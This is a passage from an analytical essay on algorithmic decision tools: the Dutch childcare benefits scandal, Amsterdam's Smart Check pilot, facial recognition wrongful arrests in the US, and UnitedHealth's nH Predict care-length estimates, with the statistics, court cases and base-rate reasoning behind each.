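### The model's share of the harm

The benefits agency's study found that about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people whose claims the model selected are also recognised victims of the scandal. By mid-2021, 19,000 parents had received compensation, and many more have qualified since, so the model selected fewer than three in ten of the victims. Even those 5,500 may have got into trouble through some other check.

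Officials identified the other victims in different ways. In the case that first drew wide attention, which the National Ombudsman examined in 2017, officials had stopped the benefits of 232 families who used the same childminding agency. Risk scores occasionally contributed to group investigations like this one. A study by the accounting firm PwC, summarised by the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2023), found three preliminary fraud reports in which the scores had helped to trigger a full investigation. In another investigation that cited the scores, officials examined 41 people and stopped at least one benefit for 15 of them. PwC could not establish the consequences in every case, so the effect may be larger, but nothing suggests that scores started most of the group investigations.

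The agency's study also found no sign that officials treated people more harshly when the model had selected them. Reviewers compared 1,200 such files with 1,200 from other checks, under the supervision of two outside professors. Officials had telephoned the applicant or a third party, such as a daycare centre, in 140 of the model's cases and 83 of the others. They were also more likely to send reminders in the model's childcare cases. The choice of comparison groups weakens the finding. The group of rent benefit files turned out to be unsuitable, and the childcare group consisted of people the agency had marked as high-risk because they received large benefits. If officials treated the model's cases about as harshly as the others, that is mostly evidence of how harsh checks were in general. The study also did not assess whether the model had been right to select anyone.

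Officials checked as many claims as they had time for, so switching off the model would have changed who was checked, but not necessarily how many. Random selection would have picked more couples, more people with higher incomes and more Dutch citizens, and fewer of the parents whom a delay would hurt most. It would probably also have found fewer mistakes, and under an all-or-nothing law each mistake could cost a family the whole benefit. A model that was better at finding small errors could therefore ruin more families. Under a proportional law, Marta would have received a bill for €96 if an accurate model had flagged her claim.

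The harm was therefore severe mostly because of the law, though the model partly determined who suffered it. Amnesty, the model's best-known critic, calls it a "small but important" part of the scandal. The 2024 parliamentary inquiry concluded that the model had also led to unequal treatment and stigma. Both harm even a foreign parent whose claim passed the check.

Political pressure contributed to both. Governments had been tightening the rules on benefit fraud for decades, and the policy became harsher still from 2011. The deputy ombudsman questioned the nationality input in 2013, and in 2016 and 2017 four public bodies warned that the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. The authority evaluated the model's technical performance and how much money it brought in, but the state secretary conceded that it had not thought enough about the model's purpose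 or its results as a whole. The authority stopped using the model in November 2019, when it needed the staff to deal with a backlog of objections and complaints. It formally retired the model the following July because it broke data protection rules.

### What taxpayers got for it

Taxpayers were supposed to gain from fraud control. According to Amnesty, the authority had to show that the money it recovered covered the costs of its new methods, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as possible whether or not an accusation was correct. Applicants were also supposed to gain, and a few did. Officials raised the benefit in almost 6,000 of the cases they checked.

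O'Sullivan writes that the state benefited from correct accusations and bore none of the harm from false ones, which fell entirely on the accused. That was true for years, during which *s* in the adoption formula (the share of other people's losses that comes back to the deployer) was close to zero.

In December 2020 the government promised every wrongly accused parent at least €30,000, so the 19,000 parents paid by mid-2021 had received at least €570 million. By 2022 the government had budgeted more than €5 billion for the whole recovery operation, and later budgets raised the figure. Officials reduced or stopped roughly 17,000 of the 26,000 childcare claims that the model selected. Even if each of those decisions had saved €10,000, the total would be €170 million, and some of that was money the parents were entitled to. Most of the compensation is for harm unrelated to the model, so these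 figures don't show whether the software itself saved money. But the fraud policy as a whole almost certainly cost taxpayers far more than it saved them.

The compensation also came too late to influence the people who adopted the policy. If the government had expected in 2013 to pay €30,000 for each false accusation, it would have had a strong reason to check its accusations first.

The Dutch are still debating such tools. In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because it risks discrimination, according to NL Times' *Recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026).

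### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

Officials in Amsterdam's welfare department believed that a better model could catch fraud without treating people unfairly. They spent five years on Smart Check, a tool for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city let the work be followed by journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, who published their findings in 2025.

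The city did most of what experts on responsible AI recommend. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, it brought in consultants and academics, audited the model for bias and chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect. It also consulted a council of welfare recipients, which sharply criticised the project. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for the tool lists a privacy assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethics guide.

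MIT Technology Review reported that Smart Check used 15 characteristics of an applicant, such as assets and previous benefit claims, and left out nationality and gender. In early tests, the model still wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The developers responded by reweighting the training data, giving some past cases more influence on the model and others less. This weakens the link between belonging to a group and getting a high score. On past cases, it brought the groups' rates of wrongful flags much closer together.

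The city then tried Smart Check on real applications in 2023. The bias had reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than foreigners. The Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of the project also mentions bias against women. Reweighting had removed a pattern from the old cases, but new applicants did not necessarily follow it.

Smart Check was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The system was "still not fair and effective", according to the version of the MIT Technology Review story published by the Pulitzer Center. Without a gain in accuracy, the city had little to justify the unfairness, and political opposition was growing. The register lists September 2023 as the tool's end date, and Lighthouse reports that the city shelved the whole project in autumn 2024.

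Lighthouse calls the system a failure, which is fair to say of the software, but the pilot worked well as a way to decide whether to use it. Amsterdam lost several hundred thousand euros but found the problem before the tool became routine, whereas the tax authority ran its model for more than six years. The comparison with caseworkers was especially valuable, because a model can look accurate on paper and still add nothing to what staff already do.

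Few outsiders can check such a result. Amsterdam gave the journalists its models and documents, but European privacy law prevented it from sharing data on the real applicants. The journalists sent their code to the city, whose staff ran it and returned only totals. A claimant trying to show that a model was biased would have a much harder time.

### Cases still open in South Africa and the United Kingdom

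South Africa's courts are considering what recourse people need when software rejects them for a benefit. The Social Relief of Distress grant now pays R370 a month, about $23, to about 8 million people with almost no income. The government checks applicants' eligibility against bank accounts and official databases. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that any deposit could count as income, even a loan or money received for someone else. The number of recipients fell from 16 million to 5.6 million by 2022, though new regulations took effect that year, so automation may not account for the entire fall. In January 2025 the High Court struck down several of the rules, finding an "ulterior purpose" to exclude people, and ordered the government to accept applications in person (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior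 purpose’ to exclude people*). At the appeal hearing in August 2026, the groups that brought the case put the database error rate at 33% and said that officials reject 99% of appeals (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). If both figures are right, appeals correct very few of the mistakes. The government's lawyers conceded that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people but said that those people could appeal. They also said that manual processing for some 15 million people would cause "administrative paralysis" (Damons, 2026, *South Africa*). The court had not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

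In 2026 the United Kingdom's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that picks benefit claims for review. The department already had a model that flags suspicious requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained an internal assessment of that earlier model, which the Guardian reported on in December 2024. The assessment found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in whom the model selected for investigation. It did not cover race or sex. The department defended the model partly by saying that a person always makes the final decision. That offers limited reassurance, because officials also made every decision about the claims that the Dutch model selected.

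## Police facial recognition and wrongful arrests

Police facial recognition software suggests who might be in a picture, and a person makes the final decision. Many departments' written policies say that officers may treat a suggestion only as a lead. Even so, US police have arrested at least 18 people after the software wrongly suggested them as matches. Some of them spent months in jail over crimes in places they had never visited.

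### How a face search works

A search starts with a picture of an unknown person, often from a security camera. Police compare this picture, called the probe, with a gallery of photographs of identified people, such as mugshots or driver's licence photos.

1. The software finds the face in the probe and may resize or sharpen it.
2. A neural network turns the face into a template, typically a list of a few hundred numbers. Developers train the network so that two photographs of the same person produce similar lists.
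3. The software measures the distance between the probe's template and every template in the gallery, and converts each distance into a similarity score.
4. It returns either all the faces that score above a threshold or a ranked list of the closest ones, which can run to hundreds.

Facial recognition measures similarity as a proxy for identity. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) explains that a "93% match" does not mean a 93% chance that two pictures show the same person. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed the complaint for Robert Dillon, a Florida crab fisherman whom police wrongly arrested in 2024. A ranked list of matches also puts someone at the top even when the culprit's photograph is not in the database being searched.

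Unlocking a phone is a one-to-one check, in which the phone compares the face in front of it with its owner's stored template. Apple puts the chance that a random stranger could unlock an iPhone this way at less than one in a million. A police search is one-to-many. It compares one face with every face in a gallery, and each comparison is another opportunity for a mistake.

Suppose the police software is as good as the phone, with a one-in-a-million chance of a false match in each comparison. If that chance is *f*, searching a gallery of *N* people returns *N* × *f* wrong candidates on average. For a gallery of ten million, the officer gets about ten wrong candidates, plus the culprit if they are in the gallery.

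The officer doesn't know whether the culprit is in the gallery. Suppose the culprit is there half the time, and the software always returns the culprit in those cases. Over 100 searches it returns 50 right candidates and about 1,000 wrong ones, so a candidate picked at random has less than a 5% chance of being the culprit. For there to be only one wrong candidate per hundred searches, *f* would have to be one in a billion. Florida's statewide system, which police used in Dillon's case, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022.

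The wrong candidates are the people in the gallery who look most like the culprit, and a larger gallery contains closer lookalikes.

### Robert Williams and the Detroit police

In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. A security contractor gave footage of the theft to the police, and an examiner at the Michigan State Police ran a blurry still through the state's facial recognition system. The system listed an old driver's licence photo of Robert Williams, a Black man from the suburb of Farmington Hills, as the ninth candidate. The examiner named him in a report to the Detroit police but warned that the report was not a positive identification or probable cause for an arrest.

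Detectives then put Williams's photo in a line-up of six and showed it to the contractor who had reviewed the footage. She had never seen the thief in person, but she picked Williams, and the police got a warrant. In January 2020 they arrested him in front of his wife and young daughters and locked him up for 30 hours, according to Metro Times. Williams held the still next to his own face to show the detectives that it was someone else. His lawyers' *First Amended Complaint* (2023) says officers later admitted that the computer got it wrong.

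A line-up does not independently confirm a facial recognition match. The software selects a suspect because he resembles the culprit, and police fill out the line-up with people who resemble the suspect, so he will usually look more like the culprit than anyone else on the page. If he is innocent, a witness who picks him is repeating the software's mistake. According to the Dillon complaint, this happened in more than half of the known cases.

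After the arrest, Detroit wrote its first policy specifically on facial recognition, according to a police statement quoted by WXYZ, a local television station. In 2020 the police chief, James Craig, said that the software alone would fail to solve a case 95% to 97% of the time. But in February 2023 Detroit officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for carjacking after another false match and another line-up. Fortune (2023) reported that prosecutors still called the warrant "appropriate based upon the facts" and said they had dropped the case because the victim did not come to court.

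Williams sued in 2021, and the city settled in June 2024 for $300,000. ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft* reports that the police also agreed to review their facial recognition cases from 2017 to 2023. Officers may no longer seek a warrant based only on a face match and a line-up that follows from it. The earlier policy barred them from relying on the match alone, but that did little when a line-up tainted by the match counted as a second piece of evidence. Detroit's searches have fallen 91% since 2023, according to the summary in the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). Some of the searches no longer run might have helped solve crimes, but nobody has published an estimate.

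### The known cases

By June 2026, the ACLU knew of 15 people whom US police had wrongly arrested after a false match, according to its *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). At least three more people belong on the list: Jason Vernau, named in the AI Incident Database; Alain Vizcay Osorio, arrested for cheque fraud in Florence, Kentucky, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026); and a 38-year-old in Jacksonville whom Payne (2026) calls "Nick" in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*.

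The count of eighteen includes only cases that became public, and few rules require police to disclose that they used the software. Someone who takes a plea bargain may never learn that a face search led to the arrest. Christopher Gatlin's case became public in January 2025, more than three years after police arrested him in St. Louis in August 2021. The known cases are few compared with the number of searches police run, which exceeds 8,000 a month in Florida's system alone.

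Yu and Wessler, who work on privacy at the ACLU, describe what happened to Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. A bank investigator sent a picture of someone who had made fraudulent withdrawals in Maryland to a national email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through facial recognition software and replied with Williams's name. The bank investigator passed the name to detectives in three counties without saying who had run the search or how. The detectives compared the photos by eye, thought they looked alike and got warrants without telling the court about the software. Williams, who had never been to Maryland, spent six months in jail.

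In 2025 US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a grandmother, in Tennessee for bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo had run facial recognition on the photo from a fake ID card that a suspect had used. Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo police had also run the surveillance pictures, the Fargo police chief said in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). Better software would not have prevented this mistake, because even a perfect match would have identified only the person pictured on the card, who may not have been the person who used it. Lipps spent more than five months in custody, and her bank transactions showed that she had been in Tennessee, according to A&E Crime + Investigation. She has sued for $10 million.

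Most of these mistakes would have come to light with a few basic checks.

| Person | Police | Arrest | Time held | Evidence that police missed or ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | Woodbridge, New Jersey | 2019 | 10 days | DNA and fingerprint results, still pending |
| Michael Oliver | Detroit | 2019 | 3 days | Tattoos covering both arms |
| Kimberlee Williams | Three Maryland counties | 2021 | 6 months | Social media posts from Oklahoma |
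| Robert Dillon | Jacksonville Beach, Florida | 2024 | 1 night | He lived 300 miles away, and the culprit was a "regular" at the restaurant |
| Trevis Williams | New York | 2025 | 2 days | He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect |
| Angela Lipps | Fargo, North Dakota | 2025 | Over 5 months | Bank transactions in Tennessee |

Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina, spent nearly three months in jail over a stolen car in Jacksonville after facial recognition software scored him as an 85% match. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026, but by then he had lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children, WSOC-TV's *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice* reported.

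Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for excessive trust in a machine's output. The Dutch officials who checked benefit claims did not see the model's scores, but a detective usually gets a face, a name and a number that looks scientific. Comparing the pictures by eye is a weak safeguard. Even professional face examiners made mistakes about 30% of the time on simulated searches, according to the Dillon complaint. An officer can also know the rules and still rely on a match. In Reno, Nevada, an officer arrested Jason Killinger in 2023 because a casino's software had matched him to a man the casino had banned. The officer later testified that such an arrest needed corroboration and that he had none, Biometric Update reported.

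Face searches change who is at risk of wrongful arrest. When police can search a statewide gallery of driver's licence photos, anyone with a licence can become a suspect in a town they have never visited. No witness in Jacksonville Beach would have given police the name of a fisherman 300 miles away. Without a face search, a detective in these cases might still have arrested another innocent person, perhaps because of a mistaken eyewitness.

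The sheriff of Pinellas County, whose office runs Florida's system, blames the officers who used it. His office says that facial recognition alone cannot establish probable cause, and that it required Jacksonville Beach to train its officers before they used the system, according to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*. He has a point, since matches were also "strictly investigative leads" under the city's own policy. But the policy did not specify what other evidence officers needed or what they had to tell a judge. And according to the complaint, at least 196 other agencies used the system in 2022, and the sheriff's office does not audit how they use it.

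### Unequal errors

Most of the people on the ACLU's list are Black, and researchers have been measuring unequal errors in face software for years. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. The programs were wrong up to 34.7% of the time for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of the time for lighter-skinned men. All three companies soon released versions with much smaller gaps. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching two faces, though people often cite the study as evidence about police searches.

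The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face-matching algorithms on about 18 million photographs in 2019. In one-to-one checks, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. In one-to-many searches, African American women had the highest rates of false matches, though a few of the most accurate algorithms showed almost no difference between groups. Several algorithms from Chinese developers did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the photographs used in training affect accuracy.

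The software has improved greatly since then. In NIST's ongoing tests, the best algorithms miss the right person in roughly one search in a thousand, even in a gallery of 12 million, if the photographs are good. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the top-ranked algorithms also show very small differences between groups, and that Dillon is white. Kimberlee Williams is also white. Bias in the software therefore can't be the whole explanation for these arrests, though it may be part of it.

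The algorithm a particular police force has bought may also perform worse than the best ones. In December 2025 the UK government published the National Physical Laboratory's tests of the software that police were using to search the Police National Database. The testers searched for people who were not in the gallery, so any candidate the software returned was wrong. At a low threshold, it returned a wrong candidate in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women.

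Police leaders already knew about the bias. According to the Guardian, they had raised the threshold for a possible match in 2024 to reduce the bias, then lowered it again the following month because forces complained about losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Innocent people on the candidate lists usually didn't know they were listed, so they could not complain. The government said it had bought a new algorithm that showed no statistically significant bias in testing.

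### More accurate searches, and more of them

London's Metropolitan Police also uses live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist of several thousand wanted people. In the year to September 2025, it scanned about 3 million faces, made 962 arrests and had 10 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. Eight of the 10 people wrongly flagged were Black, though 10 cases are too few to estimate a rate for each group. The short watchlist helps explain why there were so few mistakes, since the software compares each face with thousands of others instead of millions.

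Suppose police across the country adopt software that is five times as accurate and scan 600 million faces a year, 200 times as many. They would get 400 false alerts instead of 10 (10 × 200 ÷ 5). Each person scanned would be less likely to be wrongly flagged, but police would wrongly flag 40 times as many people. Better software reduces the total only if accuracy improves faster than use grows. Cheaper and more reliable software gives police a reason to search more often, including for minor offences. It may also make officers less careful, because a detective who has seen 50 correct matches in a row has little reason to spend an afternoon checking the next one.

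More false matches do not have to lead to more wrongful arrests, because an officer can still discard a bad lead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* calls such errors "as much human as machine".

### What the searches achieve

Facial recognition is supposed to benefit the public by helping police catch more criminals, and sometimes it does. In 2018 New York detectives requested 7,024 face searches, which produced 1,851 possible matches and led to 998 arrests, according to the police commissioner at the time. That year police in Maryland used a face search to identify the man who had killed five people at the Capital Gazette newspaper, after he refused to give his name. Investigators also use face matching to identify children in abuse images whom they might not otherwise find.

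A search can also help a defendant. Andrew Conlyn of Florida was charged with vehicular homicide over a crash in which he said he had been the passenger. His lawyer used Clearview AI, which searches billions of photos from the web, to find the stranger who had pulled him from the wreck. The stranger confirmed that Conlyn had been in the passenger seat, and prosecutors dropped the case. Few defence lawyers have access to such software.

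Arrest figures don't show how many cases police would have solved without facial recognition. A better test is to compare changes in cities that adopt it with changes in cities that don't. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues did this for 268 US cities in *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2024). They found that violent crime, especially homicide, fell after adoption, and that racial gaps in arrests for violence did not widen. A 2022 study, also led by Johnson, had linked facial recognition to wider racial gaps in arrests overall. Neither result is conclusive, because a department that buys facial recognition often buys other technology or changes its tactics around the same time. The benefits are probably real and go mostly to victims of crime and the general public, while the harm from a false match falls almost entirely on the person misidentified.

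### Galleries and cameras

Even software that is equally accurate for everyone puts some groups at greater risk if its gallery is mostly mugshots. Suppose a group makes up 20% of a city's residents but half of the people in its mugshot gallery. A member of that group is four times as likely to be in the gallery as a resident outside the group, and only someone in the gallery can become a false match. People who were arrested but never convicted often stay in the gallery.

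Adding driver's licence photos to the gallery, as Florida does, spreads the risk more evenly, but the much larger gallery produces more false candidates. In 2016 researchers at Georgetown University estimated that half of American adults were in a police face recognition network. Most of them had agreed only to have their picture taken for a licence.

The location of cameras affects whose images police run through facial recognition. Amnesty International's volunteers mapped cameras in New York and reported in 2022 that, in the Bronx, Brooklyn and Queens, neighbourhoods with more non-white residents had more of them. Some of these neighbourhoods may also have more crime, which would give police a reason to put cameras there. But the cameras also record residents who have done nothing wrong more often. Enough cameras could let a government track a whole population, as in Xinjiang.

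### Present rules and immigration officers

More than 20 US cities and other jurisdictions ban police from using facial recognition, and states including Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts and Montana restrict it. Indiana has a rule similar to Detroit's. The European Union's AI Act has banned most live face matching by police in public places since February 2025, with exceptions such as searches for kidnapping victims.

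Elsewhere in the United States, officers mostly work under departmental policies, which are easy to ignore. According to Osorio's lawsuit, the Florence police policy treated a face match only as a lead. Osorio still went to jail. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss the lawsuit. According to ID Tech, he ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also found that the detective could not, at this stage, claim qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they have violated clearly established law.

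If other courts agree, wrongful arrests will cost police more, which would raise *s*, the share of the harm that comes back to the deployer. So far the payments have been small and slow. A Louisiana sheriff's office paid $200,000 to Randal Quran Reid, who spent nearly a week in jail in Georgia, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*. Defendants can challenge a match only if police disclose it. The ACLU of Ohio says police in Cleveland concealed a face search from the judge who approved a search warrant in a murder case. The trial judge threw out the evidence, but in September 2025 an appeals court sent the case back for further findings.

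Immigration officers have fewer constraints. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) can search Florida's gallery, and since 2025 its officers have also carried a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An officer points the phone at someone's face, and the app searches government databases of about 200 million images. The news site 404 Media, which revealed the app, reported that people cannot refuse a scan and that the government keeps the photos, including those of US citizens, for 15 years. Illinois and Chicago said in a January 2026 lawsuit that officers had used the app more than 100,000 times.

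Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in 2025 that ICE officials had described a match in the app as a "definitive" determination of a person's immigration status. According to Thompson, an ICE officer may ignore a birth certificate that contradicts the match, whereas the usual police policy requires detectives to look for other evidence after a match.

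## Insurers' predictions of how long patients need care

After a stroke or a broken hip, an older American often goes from the hospital to a skilled nursing facility for a few weeks of nursing and physical therapy. Most people on Medicare, the US public health insurance for those aged 65 and over, now get their coverage through a private insurer, under a program called Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount per member, and the insurer decides whether a stay is medically necessary and when to stop paying for it.

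UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long each patient will stay in care. Its Optum division, which also sold the cost-based hospital risk score, bought the tool's maker, naviHealth, in 2020. Former patients and their families have accused UnitedHealth of using the estimates in place of doctors' decisions. The company says a doctor makes every decision to deny coverage.

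### From similar patients to a number of days

According to KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*, nH Predict searches millions of medical records for patients with similar diagnoses, ages and existing conditions. It uses those patients' experience to estimate what care a new patient will need and for how long. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), a court filing with sworn statements from company staff, gives more detail. Besides the length of stay, the tool estimates how far the patient will recover, how much therapy they will get, how likely they are to return to hospital and what help they will need afterwards. All the tool's data comes from stays in skilled nursing facilities.

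These estimates are useful for planning. If a woman who lives alone will probably go home in her third week, her family can arrange a home nurse in the second.

Suppose the tool finds ten earlier patients like her, who stayed 9, 11, 12, 13, 14, 16, 18, 20, 24 and 29 days. The average, 16.6 days, is a sensible basis for booking the nurse but a bad one for deciding when to end payment, because four of the ten stayed longer, one of them by 12 days.

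Length of stay is also only an indirect measure of need, since some of the earlier patients may have left because their insurer stopped paying. If an insurer stopped paying for all ten on day 17 and the developer added the shortened stays to its data, the average for the next patient would fall to 14.3 days, even though nobody had recovered faster.

Outsiders can't tell whether this has happened with nH Predict. When STAT News investigated nH Predict in 2023, naviHealth had published no study of the tool's performance on real patients, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's "Denied by AI" series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024).

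### How an estimate can become a deadline

nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old from Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine, would need 16.6 days of care. On the 17th day her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying because it had concluded that she could return to the apartment where she lived alone. Security Health Plan is one of several companies that have used the tool. STAT opened its investigation with Walter's story, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page for the series includes an extract.

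According to UnitedHealth, nurses and therapists called care coordinators use the estimate to help set a date for reviewing the patient's case. On that date, the coordinator collects records from the nursing facility and either approves more days or refers the case to a physician. UnitedHealth says only the physician can deny coverage, by applying Medicare's rules to the individual patient, and that its physicians do not rely on nH Predict when they do so.

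Even on this account, the estimate influences when a patient first risks losing coverage. That may do no harm if the physician considers the case afresh. But Kelly's *Suit Accuses UnitedHealth of Using AI to Wrongfully Deny MA Care* cites a STAT report, based on internal documents, that managers pressed naviHealth staff to keep stays close to the tool's targets and that staff who missed them risked discipline. The goal was to keep stays within 1% of the predicted days, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen. UnitedHealth told STAT that the tool is "used as a guide" and does not decide coverage.

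For a stay like Walter's, 1% is about four hours. If the goal applied to the average of many stays, staff could have made exceptions, but a coordinator who allowed one patient ten extra days would have had to offset them with shorter stays for other patients.

Both accounts can be true, because a physician can sign every denial while staff under pressure to meet a target decide which cases the physician sees and when.

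### What the Lokken lawsuit can settle

In November 2023 the estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. Arnall Golden Gregory's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit* quotes their accusation that the company used AI "in place of real medical professionals". The AI Incident Database summarises other allegations, including that patients rarely got more than 14 days in a nursing home before UnitedHealth stopped paying, although their plans typically covered up to 100. The company also allegedly refused to show patients or doctors the tool's reports, saying they were proprietary.

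These remain allegations. The 14-day figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 100 days are a maximum for people who still need skilled care every day, and a shorter stay may be appropriate.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. The remaining contract dispute is over whether UnitedHealth kept the promise it made in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The court will not decide whether any of the patients needed more days of care.

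The next major ruling came in March, when the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions. UnitedHealth must also disclose any savings on post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) that it expected from buying naviHealth, and how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who make recommendations about that care. Those records could confirm or undermine STAT's reporting. The company may keep the tool's data, rules and source code private. The court left for later whether the tool decides coverage.

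In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to proceed on behalf of all affected members. A trial could start in December 2027 at the earliest.

The two sides also disagree about how much the plaintiffs could recover if they win. According to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), filed in August, one measure of the loss is the extra premium that members paid for clinician reviews they did not get. UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which generally bars lawsuits over prices that companies have filed with a regulator. A premium refund would reach members who never needed a nursing home, but it could be tiny compared with what a family paid for months of care. As an alternative, the plaintiffs propose ordinary compensation for breach of contract.

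### Denial rates at three insurers

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, provides the best evidence on the scale of denials. It draws on more than 280,000 pages of company documents and covers the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. The table shows how often each insurer denied requests to admit patients to skilled nursing facilities and to rehabilitation hospitals, which offer more intensive therapy.

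| Insurer and type of facility | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, skilled nursing | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Humana, skilled nursing | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS, skilled nursing | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |
| UnitedHealthcare, rehabilitation hospital | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Humana, rehabilitation hospital | 55.4% | 42.3% | 49.5% | 51.3% |
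| CVS, rehabilitation hospital | 39.3% | 37.9% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for requests to admit patients to skilled nursing rose ninefold, and 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed those requests. The lawsuit's central allegation is that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to end stays that had already begun, so the rise in denials, which people often cite as evidence against the tool, doesn't measure the practice the lawsuit mainly concerns.

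The tool did have some part in admissions. Until May 2023, naviHealth staff ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred a request for skilled nursing to a physician for possible denial. A company presentation from January 2022 also described staff using the tool "to determine optimal [post-acute care] placement" for patients still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the presentation was wrong if it implied that the tool decided admissions.

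Other figures suggest that the tool cannot explain the whole increase. UnitedHealth says under oath that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for rehabilitation or long-term hospitals, and the court found that the plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary. Yet those hospitals account for about 40% of the increase in UnitedHealthcare's denials from 2019 to 2022. Humana, which had hired naviHealth in 2017, had a slightly lower denial rate for skilled nursing in 2022 than in 2019.

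An insurer can deny more care with or without a prediction. Humana's denial rate for long-term hospitals rose after training sessions that stressed how expensive those hospitals were. The Senate subcommittee found no evidence showing whether software was involved.

### What happens to 1,000 denials

Medicare Advantage insurers received more than 46 million requests for advance approval in 2022 and denied about 3.4 million of them, wholly or in part. Patients appealed fewer than 10% of those denials, and insurers reversed more than 80% of those appealed. Later counts by KFF, a health research organisation, are similar. In 2024 patients appealed just under 12% of denials and won about four in five appeals.

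If patients appeal 100 of 1,000 denials and win 80 of those appeals, the 900 who don't appeal pay for the care themselves, accept something cheaper or go without.

The 80% reversal rate among the 100 appealed denials may not apply to the 900 that weren't appealed, because people choose whether to appeal. If it did apply, another 720 denials would have been reversed on appeal. Patients with the strongest cases, or with a doctor willing to write letters, may be more likely to appeal, in which case the 900 contain fewer mistakes than that. But the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal, and they may have had excellent cases. Based on the appeals alone, the number of reversible denials could be anywhere from 80 to 980.

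Some appeals succeed because the doctor supplies a test result left out earlier, so a successful appeal does not always mean that the first decision was unreasonable.

The Lokken complaint wrongly infers that nH Predict's error rate is over 90% from the fact that patients won more than 90% of their appeals. News reports repeated the figure widely. The figure covers only the denials that people appealed, and nobody has measured how many of the others were wrong.

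A better method is to check a sample of all denials, including those nobody appealed. The inspector general of the US health department did this for requests from 2019 and found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's rules and should have been approved. At that rate, 130 of the 1,000 denials would be wrong. Even if all 80 successful appeals were among them, 50 patients would have lost care they were entitled to and never had the decision corrected. The review covered many kinds of care and did not test nH Predict, but the inspector general listed post-acute care among the areas where wrongful denials were most likely.

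Patients who are already in a nursing home have less time to object. They typically get a notice about two days before coverage ends, and a detailed explanation only if they appeal.

### A mistake that saves money

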